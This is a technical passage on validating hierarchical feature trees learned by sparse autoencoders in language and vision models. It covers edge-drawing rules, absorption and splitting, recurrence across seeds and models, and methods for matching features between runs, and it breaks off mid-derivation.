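# Recurrence across seeds, dictionary sizes, layers and models as a test of feature hierarchies

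## Checking a feature tree without a human taxonomy

A feature tree orders, from broad to narrow, the concepts that a neural network represents internally. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network through its internal parts, extract such trees from language and vision models. One branch might run from a feature that responds to text about music, through a feature for jazz, to a feature for the saxophonist John Coltrane. Researchers usually check a tree by comparing it with an existing human classification. This works badly where the network has arranged its concepts in a way that no human classification records. Researchers can also repeat the extraction after changing something, such as the random seed or the model, and see whether the same branches reappear.

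### Activations, dictionaries and trees

Each layer of a language model produces a long vector of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment in a sentence. Single entries are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, the vector for "Coltrane" in a record review is roughly a sum of a few directions, including one for music and one for jazz.

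A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to recover such directions without labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list $f$ of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's activation and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the encoder, the decoder and the training loss as

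$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}, \qquad L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda S(f).$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f$ to zero. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $S$ on activity, weighted by $\lambda$. $S$ is commonly the sum of the activations. Some variants, such as the TopK SAE, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

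The learned directions, the columns of $W_{dec}$, form the dictionary. The researcher chooses its size, which usually exceeds the number of entries in $x$. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection includes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the same small language model, Gemma 2 2B.

A standard dictionary is a flat list. The links between features come from a later analysis, or from an SAE design with some nesting built in. Most methods define a link by firing patterns: "music" is the parent of "jazz" if "music" is active whenever "jazz" is. The share of the child's activations on which the parent is also active is the activation coverage,

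$$\text{coverage}(p, c) = P(p \text{ active} \mid c \text{ active}).$$

If "jazz" fires on 1,000 passages and "music" fires on 950 of those, the coverage is 0.95. A parent-child link is looser than "is a kind of". Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, count "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis" because it is a more specific aspect of the same subject. In that sense, Coltrane can be a child of "jazz" though he is not a kind of jazz. A feature that fires on almost every English sentence would also have high coverage of "jazz" without being its parent, so *Tree SAE* (2026) treats coverage as necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child link.

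### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting complicates any tree built from SAE features. When the dictionary grows, several narrower features can replace one broad feature. For example, a small dictionary may have a single jazz feature where a larger one has separate features for bebop and swing. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear case in Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fired on words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another on words beginning with a capital "L". A split does not always reveal a hierarchy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a feature for "bank" that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". The narrower features are clearer, but they share only a spelling, not a broader concept.

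Feature absorption occurs when a broad feature fails to fire on cases it should cover because a narrower feature fires instead. Suppose the "music" feature fires on reviews of every musician except Coltrane, because the "John Coltrane" feature's direction already includes the music direction. Inspecting the examples that activate "music" most strongly would not reveal the problem. In the case that Chanin and colleagues examined most closely, a feature for words beginning with "s" did not fire on the word "short", while a feature specific to "short" fired and supplied the missing information.

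The training loss causes absorption. Chanin and colleagues built an artificial data set in which a parent feature was present in 25% of inputs and its child in 5%, always together with the parent. The SAE learned a parent feature that switched off when the child was present and a child feature whose direction included the parent's. Reconstruction stayed perfect, while the average number of active features for this pair fell from 0.30 to 0.25 per input. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains both splitting and absorption as turning a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, which a sparse objective favours. Full absorption reduces the coverage of a sensible parent-child link to zero, so SAEs, the usual tool for extracting hierarchies, inherently tend to obscure them.

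### What a human taxonomy can and cannot validate

The standard reference taxonomies are WordNet, a database begun at Princeton in 1985 that arranges English words by meaning, and the biological classification of species. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) checked features against WordNet in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE on each of the 40 layers of the vision model DINOv2, using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 1,000 classes come from WordNet. For each feature, they listed the classes on which it fired, found the smallest WordNet category that contained them all, and computed the share of that category's classes that the feature covered. They call this share ontological coverage, which is different from activation coverage. One feature at layer 24 fired on seven bird species and scored 0.119, because ImageNet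 has many more bird classes. At layer 36, 90 features that fired on more than one class scored 1.0, with categories such as whales, warships and woodwind instruments.

Agreement with a human taxonomy is evidence that the model groups some things as people do, and human labels are useful for detecting a dictionary that has learned nothing. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that scores based on matching features to human annotations dropped sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations. Some scores that used no labels hardly changed, and one ranked the untrained SAE above the trained ones. A tree that fits WordNet closely is therefore unlikely to be noise.

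Checking a feature tree against a human taxonomy can reject a hierarchy that the network has and people lack. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) says that research on explainable AI presupposes, without warrant, that networks learn the same concepts as humans. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) draws on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that change a network's answer but not a person's. These examples are evidence that networks rely partly on features people do not use, such as a texture typical of sweaters. Both arguments concern single concepts, but they also matter for trees, because the edges between nodes can hardly have human counterparts if the nodes have none.

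Grandien and colleagues found a milder case in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. One parent feature, "pool", had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards beneath it. Any WordNet category broad enough to cover all three would also include many other objects, so the feature would score poorly under Olson and colleagues' method. Yet the branch looks like a correct description of how CLIP arranges images, and it obviously comes from the English word. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that the ImageNet hierarchy is not necessarily the most comprehensive or universal taxonomy of visual concepts.

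The opposite error is to credit a tree for matching expectations that the experimenter introduced. People who name features see patterns readily. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% for sentences picked at random. Labellers who can name random directions can probably also find parents for them in a tree.

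A study's design can also favour the hierarchy its researchers expect. Olson and colleagues trained on photographs collected to fill WordNet categories, which makes groupings that follow WordNet more likely to appear. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) went further and sized the nested groups of an SAE to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in a species tree, then compared the result with that same tree. Agreement under these conditions is still evidence, but it is weaker than it would be if the taxonomy had played no part in the set-up.

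### Recurrence as the criterion

Recurrence is a standard that needs no taxonomy. Song and colleagues argue for applying it to single features. They say random initialisation can produce features that are artefacts of one training run, so a feature that recurs across runs is more likely to be a stable abstraction learned from the data. They want this consistency to become an essential criterion for judging SAEs, partly because individual features often fail to reappear under a new seed.

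The argument carries over to edges, with a stricter demand. Let $E$ be the set of edges in one tree and $E'$ the set in another, and let $m$ be a rule that assigns to each feature of the first run its match in the second, if it has one. The edge recurrence is

$$R = \frac{|\{(p,c) \in E : (m(p), m(c)) \in E'\}|}{|E|}.$$

A tree is evidence of structure to the extent that its recurrence $R$ exceeds a stated null baseline $R_0$ when the seed, dictionary size, layer or model family changes. The baseline is the agreement expected with no shared structure of the kind being tested. Each result applies only to the particular change tested. For example, if 400 of 1,000 edges return under a new seed, that is meaningful evidence of structure that persists across seeds when the baseline is 50 edges, but almost no evidence when the baseline is 380.

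Edge recurrence requires the parent-child links between features to recur, as well as the features themselves. Two runs may both contain "music", "jazz" and "John Coltrane", but "John Coltrane" may be a child of "jazz" in the first run and of a feature for biographies in the second, where "jazz" has no children. Node recurrence would then be perfect for these three features, even though the branch did not recur.

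Recurrence also requires more than a tree of the same shape. Grandien and colleagues trained each of their SAE types from three seeds and compared the resulting graphs. For one design with nested sparsity levels, the graphs averaged 3,341 features (standard deviation 19) and 6,170 edges (standard deviation 81). They concluded that the learned structures are not sensitive to the training process. Similar counts are not enough to support that conclusion, since two trees can each have 6,170 edges and share none of them. Another design, the H-SAE, produced 5,776 edges in every run because its architecture fixes the number, yet its parent features were mostly more specific than their children, the reverse of what a hierarchy requires.

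Recurrence scores need a null baseline because partly random SAEs have scored about as high as fully trained ones on other measures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns of SAEs at random values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing. Neither test concerned edges, and a high recurrence score may be harder to get from partly random SAEs, but without a baseline it would be unclear how much of the score reflected learned structure. One baseline, shuffling the edges among the same features, tests whether the links carry information beyond the features themselves. Another, training an SAE on a network with random weights, tests whether the network's training contributed anything.

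### Four meanings of "real structure"

Researchers who call a feature tree real may mean that it reflects the extraction method, one model's activations, the training data, or the world. Recurrence can support any of these claims, depending on what the experimenter varied and what they held fixed.

A tree may recur reliably only because the method produces it. Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues with data from just two featureless clouds of points. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two, so the objective can favour splitting features even when the data has no finer structure. If such splits are arbitrary, changing the dictionary seed will expose them, because the next run will divide the clouds differently. A systematic bias is harder to detect.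 The pressure toward absorption, for example, is part of the loss and acts under every seed. Separating the effects of the method from the structure of the model requires changing the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty, the SAE design, or the whole procedure for drawing edges. Running the unchanged method on data known to contain no hierarchy also helps.

The parts of a feature tree that recur across seeds and dictionary sizes are good candidates for properties of one model's activations, at least at the layer tested. Trying other layers shows whether those parts appear only there. Recurrence is still only evidence of how the network represents things. Shi and colleagues distinguish identifying a direction from showing that the network uses it, which takes an intervention, and the same distinction applies to the tree's edges.

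Varying the model seed, and then the model family, tests whether the tree is specific to that one network or would appear in any model trained on the same material. The model seed is easy to confuse with the dictionary seed, but varying one can give different results from varying the other. *PhysSAE* (2026) varied both for networks trained to solve physical equations. Across dictionary seeds, matched features had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35, where 1 would mean identical directions. But across model seeds, a measure of causal localisation, roughly how narrowly an effect can be attributed to particular features, stayed stable.

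A network with random weights is a useful control because a feature tree that appears in it can't reflect anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs trained on such networks can get explanation scores surprisingly close to those from trained models. It suggests that an untrained network may preserve or amplify sparse structure already in its inputs.

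When separately trained models agree, the agreement may still come from their training data. CLIP's "pool" branch would very likely reappear if CLIP were retrained from a new seed on the same English captions, and it might reappear with a different architecture. French captions would give the branch much less support, because French calls the swimming pool "piscine" and the game "billard". Only a change of data can distinguish a regularity in the corpus from one in the things the corpus describes, and the change has to be large, such as using another language or replacing text with sound recordings.

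For some trees, even agreement between models trained on different kinds of data may not show whether a branch reflects the subject itself or human convention. Species have a history of common descent that biologists can check against fossils and DNA, whatever anyone has written about them, but jazz is a genre partly because musicians, critics and record shops have treated it as one. If models trained on record reviews and models trained on recordings both placed Coltrane under jazz, it would still be unclear how much of that branch came from the sound and how much from a convention that shaped both the reviews and the music.

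## How a feature tree is built

The rule for drawing edges limits which edges can recur. Researchers can apply such a rule to a finished dictionary or build it into the SAE's training.

### Edges drawn after training

The simplest procedure is to train an ordinary SAE, run it over a large body of text and compute the activation coverage for each possible pair of parent $p$ and child $c$. A feature counts as active on an input $x$ if its activation $f(x)$ is above zero. If the coverage exceeds a chosen threshold, $p$ becomes a parent of $c$.

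*Tree SAE* documents two ways this rule produces false edges. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, one feature fired on 20% of the test tokens and had no discernible meaning. Its direction lay close to the main axis along which the model's activations vary. It fired so often that most of the interpretable features had perfect coverage with it as their parent. The other error involved a feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its three children under the rule were more specific time features, but the third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was only faintly active on those words, but coverage counts faint and strong activations equally.

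Both kinds of false edge could well recur. A feature that follows the main axis of variation is likely to appear in any dictionary trained on the same activations, and its false children would appear with it.

*Tree SAE* adds a reconstruction condition to exclude such pairs. It scores a pair by

$$S_{res}(p,c) = \min\left(d_c^{*\top} d_c,\; d_c^{*\top} d_p\right).$$

Here $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the directions of the parent and child features, and $d_c^*$ is a separate estimate of the child concept's direction from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish the tokens on which the child fires from all others. The score is high only if $d_p$ and $d_c$ both point partly along $d_c^*$. The time feature scored high with its two time-related children and low with the political one.

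The paper requires both conditions because this one is also not enough by itself. For a child feature that fired on "Monday", a feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe better than the time feature did.

Less obvious choices also affect which edges appear. Grandien and colleagues drew an edge when coverage, weighted by the strength of the child's activations, reached 0.9. They discarded features that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, removed parents with too many children, and dropped top-level features with fewer than five descendants. They also deleted any edge between two features that a longer path already connected.

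Each of these steps can make an edge vanish between runs when little has changed. A pair with coverage of 0.91 under one seed and 0.89 under the next loses its edge. Deleting the shortcuts can change the edges when one run lacks an intermediate feature. Suppose one run learns "music", "jazz" and "John Coltrane" and links them in that order, while another never learns "jazz". The second run links "music" directly to "John Coltrane", an edge that the first run lacks, although both place Coltrane under music.

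The choice of rule can determine whether there is a tree at all. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) proposed the matching-pursuit SAE, which selects features one at a time so that each explains what the earlier ones left over. When Grandien and colleagues trained one on image representations from CLIP, their coverage rule found no edges. They then tried masked cosine similarity, which compares the activations of two features on the inputs where the child fires. With this rule, the same kind of dictionary gave a graph of about 504 features, but the parent was more general than the child in only 3% of the edges.

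### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian dolls, encourage a broad-to-narrow order during training. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, divide one dictionary into nested parts of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$. Each part has to reconstruct the input using only its own features:

$$\hat{x}^{(m_i)} = \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} f_j(x)\, d_j + b, \qquad L_{rec}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m_i)} \rVert_2^2.$$

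The smallest part has few features, so it tends to learn general ones. The design also penalizes absorption more heavily. If "music" is in the smallest part and "John Coltrane" is not, a "music" feature that fails to fire on Coltrane leaves the smallest reconstruction without a music component. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on Gemma 2 2B at similar sparsity. A standard measure of absorption was 51.39 for ordinary SAEs and 12.71 for a Matryoshka SAE.

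A Matryoshka SAE has no edges between features. Its nesting places "music" before "John Coltrane" in the dictionary but does not link them, so researchers draw the edges afterwards with one of the rules above. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that nesting also does not guarantee that the same features will be reused across training runs or sparsity levels.

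### Edges learned during training

The Hierarchical SAE of Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, learns features and edges together. In the main experiment it consists of four dictionaries with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features, trained on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Each feature can have one parent, which must come from the next smaller dictionary. Let $v_{\ell,i}(x)$ be the contribution of feature $i$ at level $\ell$ to the reconstruction, meaning its activation times its direction, and let $C_{\ell,i}$ be the set of its children. The loss is

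$$L = \sum_{\ell} L_{SAE,\ell} + \rho \sum_{\ell,i} \Big\lVert v_{\ell,i}(x) - \sum_{j \in C_{\ell,i}} v_{\ell+1,j}(x) \Big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where the second sum covers only features that have children. The first term is the usual SAE loss at each level. The second penalises a parent whose contribution differs from the combined contribution of its children, with a weight $\rho$ of 0.01. During training, the method also replaces a parent's contribution with that of its children 5% of the time, which pushes the two to become interchangeable.

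Training alternates between adjusting the features for 5,000 steps and updating the edges between parents and children. Each edge update assigns every child to the parent whose encoder vector is most similar to its own, except for the 20% of children whose best match is weakest, which get no parent.

For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained four separate SAEs of the same sizes and drew edges between them using the same similarity rule. Average coverage rose from 0.662 with the separate SAEs to 0.769 with the Hierarchical SAE, and the probability that a given child was active when its parent was active rose from 0.343 to 0.432. They also predicted that a parent would fire whenever at least one of its children did, and counted the mismatches. The count fell from 36.1 with the separate SAEs to 21.3 with the Hierarchical SAE, and removing the parent-child term from the loss raised it to 29.7.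 The improvement also appeared at layers 6 and 20. On another language model, Qwen3-4B, coverage rose only from 0.309 to 0.347, so even in the Hierarchical SAE a child fired without its parent about two-thirds of the time on average.

The Tree SAE makes coverage a rule of the architecture. A child's activation counts only if its parent is active:

$$f_c^*(x) = f_c(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f_p^*(x) > 0].$$

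Coverage is therefore perfect by construction, and a high coverage score for a Tree SAE is no evidence about the language model. The features sit in two or four layers, and the loss asks each layer, together with the layers above it, to reconstruct the input:

$$L_{rec}(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{x}_t - x \Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

A simplified case in *Tree SAE* explains how this loss favours the reconstruction condition. Take one concept, and a parent and child whose directions are nearly at right angles. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the cosine similarities of the two directions with the concept's direction. An ordinary SAE's loss is then about $1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2$. It can reach zero with $S_c = 1$ and $S_p = 0$, where the child represents the whole concept and the parent has nothing to do with it. The layered loss adds a term for the parent alone, which gives

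$$(1 - S_p^2) + (1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2) = 2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2 .$$

The same arrangement now has a loss of 1. The loss can still be low if the parent learns the child's concept. The paper also acknowledges that some pairs in trained Tree SAEs violate the condition.

At intervals during training, a Tree SAE takes children that have stopped firing and moves them to parents with a large accumulated loss per child. These parents fire often or reconstruct their inputs poorly. The child then learns something useful within the inputs on which its new parent fires. If "John Coltrane" could fit under either "jazz" or a feature for biographies, its place may depend on which parent had a spare child at the right moment. Seeds could therefore plausibly disagree about the tree's edges even when all the features recur.

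*Tree SAE* compared designs by sampling 100 possible parents from each SAE and training a probe for each proposed child. A parent-child pair passed if both features were among the five closest to the probe. Pairs from Tree SAEs with about 24,000 features passed more often than pairs from ordinary, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so most were not duplicates.

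### A tree in every run

These training methods return a tree whether or not the activations are tree-like. The three larger dictionaries in the Hierarchical SAE have 28,672 features between them. Since the method leaves exactly the weakest 20% without a parent, the tree will always have about 22,900 edges, even if every similarity is low. The H-SAE, a separate design by Muchane and colleagues, fixes the number of edges directly. A Tree SAE can leave features effectively without a parent by attaching them to an artificial root, but its training procedure fills the tree with children.

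Because some tree appears in every run, only the recurrence of particular edges can count as evidence. In principle this is a demanding test. A feature in the largest dictionary of a Hierarchical SAE has 8,192 possible parents, so two parents chosen at random would match about once in 8,192 cases.

Even particular edges can recur across runs when the features have no hierarchy. The Hierarchical SAE's final edges follow directly from its encoder vectors, because each child is attached to the nearest parent. If two runs learn the same vectors, they will produce the same edges, even if the vectors have no hierarchical arrangement. Shuffling the edges would not reveal the problem, because the shuffled tree would agree with the other run far less often than the real one. A better control would apply the nearest-parent rule to recurring features that are known to have no hierarchy.

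Some evidence suggests that a quota produces too many edges. When Luo and colleagues tried giving every child a parent, the mismatch count rose from 21.3 to 24.0. They treat the 20% as an adjustable setting, not as an estimate of how many features lack a parent. Shen and colleagues studied the same layer of Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of the same four sizes, using a method that can leave any feature unlinked. Of 30,718 active features, 7,091 had a parent and 19,912 had no links. The two methods train their features differently, so the counts don't directly measure error. But a difference this large suggests that many edges in the Hierarchical SAE exist because the method requires a quota of them.

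### Testing whether the edges form a sensible hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues tested whether the edges behave as they should in a hierarchy that runs from general to specific. They trained six kinds of SAE on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. They built each graph with one set of images and evaluated it with a separate set. They used the coverage rule described above to choose the edges for every design except the H-SAE, which comes with its own.

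They count a feature as specific if the images that activate it resemble one another. An edge between a parent and a child feature passes the abstractness test if the child is more specific than the parent. Siblings should also be more alike than features chosen at random. As a check, they applied the abstractness test to the known ImageNet hierarchy, and 94% of the edges passed.

The remaining measures concern activations. Besides coverage, they include how often a parent's activation is at least as strong as the child's when both fire, how often an active parent has at least one active child, and the correlation between a parent's activation and that of its strongest child.

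The results for CLIP, with means and standard deviations over three seeds, were as follows.

| SAE design | Features in graph | Edges | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 2,120 ± 42 | 3,011 ± 77 | Sensible groups, but parents often fire without any child |
| EWG-SAE (separate groups with different sparsity penalties) | 974 ± 57 | 2,641 ± 192 | No meaningful improvement on TopK |
| Matryoshka with nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 ± 99 | 1,683 ± 190 | Mostly abstract features, with no clear step from general to specific |
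| Matryoshka with nested sparsity levels | 3,341 ± 19 | 6,170 ± 81 | The only design with many features below the second level |
| H-SAE | 6,137 ± 0 | 5,776 ± 0 | Consistent joint firing, but incoherent children |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | No edges under the coverage rule |

Surprisingly, about a third of the ordinary SAE's features fitted into a graph with good scores for abstractness and sibling similarity, even though it was not trained to produce a hierarchy. The H-SAE shows most clearly why edges should not be judged by joint firing alone. One of its parent features represented kitchens and living rooms, but that feature's children had no clear connection with either.

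In every design that produced a graph, a substantial number of parent-child groups showed what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which the parent stays on but weakens as the child strengthens. A rule based only on whether features are on or off won't detect this until the parent falls to zero, at which point the edge may disappear.

The deepest graphs had a different weakness. In the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels, around 1,700 features overlapped heavily with a sibling, meaning that the two fired together on more than half of the images that activated either. If several siblings are near-duplicates, it is hard to tell which one has recurred in another run. Some branches were also spurious. One parent that responded to birds flying against an open sky had images of the moon and plants beneath it. If those images tend to occur together in the training set, such a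 branch could recur with every seed.

### Children with several parents

A tree allows each child only one parent, which can make recurrence look worse than it is. Shen and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on references to appellants in lawsuits. Three broader features, for appellate expressions, forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and parties to litigation, each covered between 92.8% and 97.7% of its activations. Only one of them can be the parent in a coverage-based tree, and a small change between seeds could change which one it is. The original edge would then fail to recur, even though the relations among the four features had hardly changed.

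Their Adaptive Graph SAE avoids the choice by testing complete sets of up to three parents. All the parents in a set must be active together on at least 40% of the child's activations. The method also scores how well the parents' combined contribution matches the child's:

$$S_{rep}(c,P) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_c - \sum_{p \in P} v_p \rVert_2^2 \mid c \text{ active}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_c \rVert_2^2 \mid c \text{ active}\right]}.$$

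As before, $v$ is a feature's activation times its direction. A set must score higher than each of its proper subsets and than other candidate sets of the same size. Adding the child must also improve the reconstruction, which excludes a child that only repeats its parents.

In the appellant case, Shen and colleagues tested how well different sets of parents predicted the child's contribution on unseen text. The best single parent scored 0.25, the best pair 0.45 and all three together 0.55. The child was active on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents were active, a much higher share than for any parent alone. Across the whole graph, 1,670 of the 7,091 features with a parent had more than one.

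Shen and colleagues also compared the methods on artificial data with 24 planted features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. The Adaptive Graph SAE recovered every feature and every set of parents. The Hierarchical SAE found 23 features but only two of the eight single-parent links. The Tree SAE found ten features and also got two of those eight links right. Neither of these two designs allows a feature to have two parents, but that does not explain their errors on the single-parent features. The Hierarchical SAE's result is particularly relevant to recurrence because it shows that a method can find nearly all the right features and still connect them wrongly.

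The comparison on real activations is harder to interpret. The researchers checked a sample of edges from each method on three criteria: whether the parents predicted the child on unseen text, whether the child added anything, and whether a language model judged the relation sensible from descriptions of the features. The Adaptive Graph SAE met all three on 69.6% of its edges, compared with 51.1% for the Hierarchical SAE and 18.8% for the Tree SAE. The first two criteria favour the Adaptive Graph SAE because they closely resemble the ones it uses to select edges. The language model's judgement is more neutral. Among single-parent edges, it accepted 76.9% from the Adaptive Graph SAE, 56.9% from the Hierarchical SAE and 23.3% from the Tree SAE. It accepted 69.1% of edges drawn between ordinary SAEs after training, more than for either tree-building method. A competitor implemented both of those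 methods, and their original developers might have got better results. Still, building a tree into training doesn't seem to guarantee better edges than looking for them afterwards.

### No test of the edges across seeds

Neither Luo and colleagues nor *Tree SAE* reports whether any edge reappears when training starts from a different seed. Luo and colleagues varied the layer, the sparsity and the language model, but compared only averages such as coverage. They found almost the same average mismatch with three measures of similarity between features, but the parents could still differ from one measure to another.

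Grandien and colleagues likewise compared only graph sizes and mean scores across their three seeds. Shen and colleagues repeated their procedure on biomedical abstracts and on Qwen3.5-2B. The share of linked features with several parents was 24.8% for the abstracts and 32.8% for Qwen3.5-2B, against 23.6% in the main experiment. These figures suggest that features with several parents are common in different settings, but they don't show that the same features recur.

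The closest result to a test of edge recurrence comes from a single training run. The Adaptive Graph SAE redraws its whole graph after each round of training, and Shen and colleagues found that 18.2% of features changed parents in an early round and 3.1% in the last. Even 3.1% is considerable, because it is about 940 features and most features have no parents (only 7,091 do). Parents would probably differ more between two dictionaries trained from different seeds, since each round here started from the previous round's features.

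Compute requirements probably don't explain why this test is missing. *Tree SAE* reports that training one of its dictionaries with about 24,000 features takes less than three GPU-hours.

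## How two feature trees are compared

An edge can recur only if both of its features have counterparts in the other run. Comparing two trees therefore starts with a rule for matching features, and the choice of rule affects every later score.

### Matching the features

The most direct rule compares decoder directions. Two features match if the cosine similarity of their directions $u$ and $v$,

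$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

reaches a threshold. The customary threshold is 0.7, which both Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) took from earlier work by Paulo and Belrose. It is loose, since matched directions can be about 46 degrees apart, but random directions would not come close to it. Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and one of these models produces vectors of 3,072 numbers. In a space of that size, the best match for a random direction among 131,072 others would have a cosine of only about 0.09.

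The simplest way to pair features is to give each one its best match, but several features can then share the same match. If "jazz" and "John Coltrane" both matched the second run's jazz feature, the edge between them would become a link from that feature to itself. One-to-one pairing prevents this. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports both the share of features whose best match has a similarity above 0.7 and a stricter count based on the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The stricter count includes a pair only if separate pairings of the encoder and decoder vectors agree on it and both similarities exceed 0.7.

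Peng and colleagues instead look for the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs above the threshold. Several pairings can reach the same maximum, so they fix a rule for breaking ties. The choice among tied pairings can change a feature's partner, and therefore which edges recur, but not the number of matches in a single comparison. Their second matching rule avoids ties by accepting a pair only if neither feature has another candidate above the threshold. Under this exclusive rule, lowering the threshold can reduce the number of matches, because features that had only one candidate may gain another.

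Researchers can also ignore directions and compare when features fire. They run both dictionaries on the same $N$ inputs and compute the Pearson correlation between the two activation records $a$ and $b$:

$$r(a,b) = \frac{\sum_n (a_n - \bar a)(b_n - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_n (a_n - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n (b_n - \bar b)^2}}.$$

The result depends on the inputs, because two features may agree on encyclopaedia articles but differ on computer code. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation, since two dictionaries of 131,072 features have about 17 billion possible pairs. Peng and colleagues therefore shortlisted 32 candidates per feature from compressed records and computed exact correlations only for those, so their activation-based counts are lower bounds.

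Unlike decoder cosines, correlation works across models. Cosines need both dictionaries to describe the same activation space, which normally means the same layer of the same network. The two models in Peng and colleagues' study produce vectors of 3,072 and 4,096 numbers, so a cosine between their features is undefined. Equal lengths would not help much, since there is no reason to expect separately trained networks to use the same coordinates. Correlation needs only shared inputs, although models that tokenize text differently would first need a common unit, such as the sentence.

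The two measures can disagree completely. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have identical directions and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. They also consider a third measure, which compares how the model's output changes when each feature's contribution is removed. If the rest of the network were linear, this similarity would equal the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine of the two directions after the network had transformed them, so features that rarely fire together could never have similar effects overall. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies an output test to matched pairs and proposes reporting how many pass alongside how many have a high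 cosine. On DINOv2, the share that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

No one-to-one rule can represent a feature that has split. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Each feature gets a mass equal to its share of the dictionary's squared activations. The cost of moving mass from feature $j$ to feature $k$ falls as their activations become more similar, and the solution is a table $P$ of the amounts moved. If $a_j$ is the mass of feature $j$, then

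$$T_{jk} = P_{jk}/a_j$$

is the fraction of $j$ that goes to $k$. In two SAEs trained on a tiny language model, features for words such as "mom" and "dad" showed why fractions are useful. The plan sent 98.75% of one feature's mass to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's mass. The first feature corresponded to roughly half of the second.

Suvorikova and colleagues also analyse an idealised split, in which several narrow features divide up the inputs of a broad one. The activation similarity between the broad feature and each narrow one is the square root of the narrow feature's share of the broad feature's squared activations. Two narrow features with equal shares would each score 0.71 and just pass a threshold of 0.7, while four would each score 0.50 and fail. Optimal transport would still divide the broad feature's mass among the four. In a similar model of absorption,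 the mass moved to the narrow feature reflects the fraction of the broad feature it has absorbed.

These results hold for small groups of features in isolation, but in a full dictionary all features draw on the same mass. The method's entropy penalty also sends a little mass to every possible partner, so even a dictionary's distance from itself is not zero. If costs were based on activations, optimal transport could compare different models, because the calculation would not require a common space.

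### Why direction matching can miss a child feature

Hierarchies create a specific problem for decoder cosines. Suppose that "jazz" never fires unless "music" does. Let $a_p$ and $a_c$ be the directions of the parent and child, and let $z_p$ and $z_c$ be their activations on some input. For any number $k$,

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + k z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - k a_p).$$

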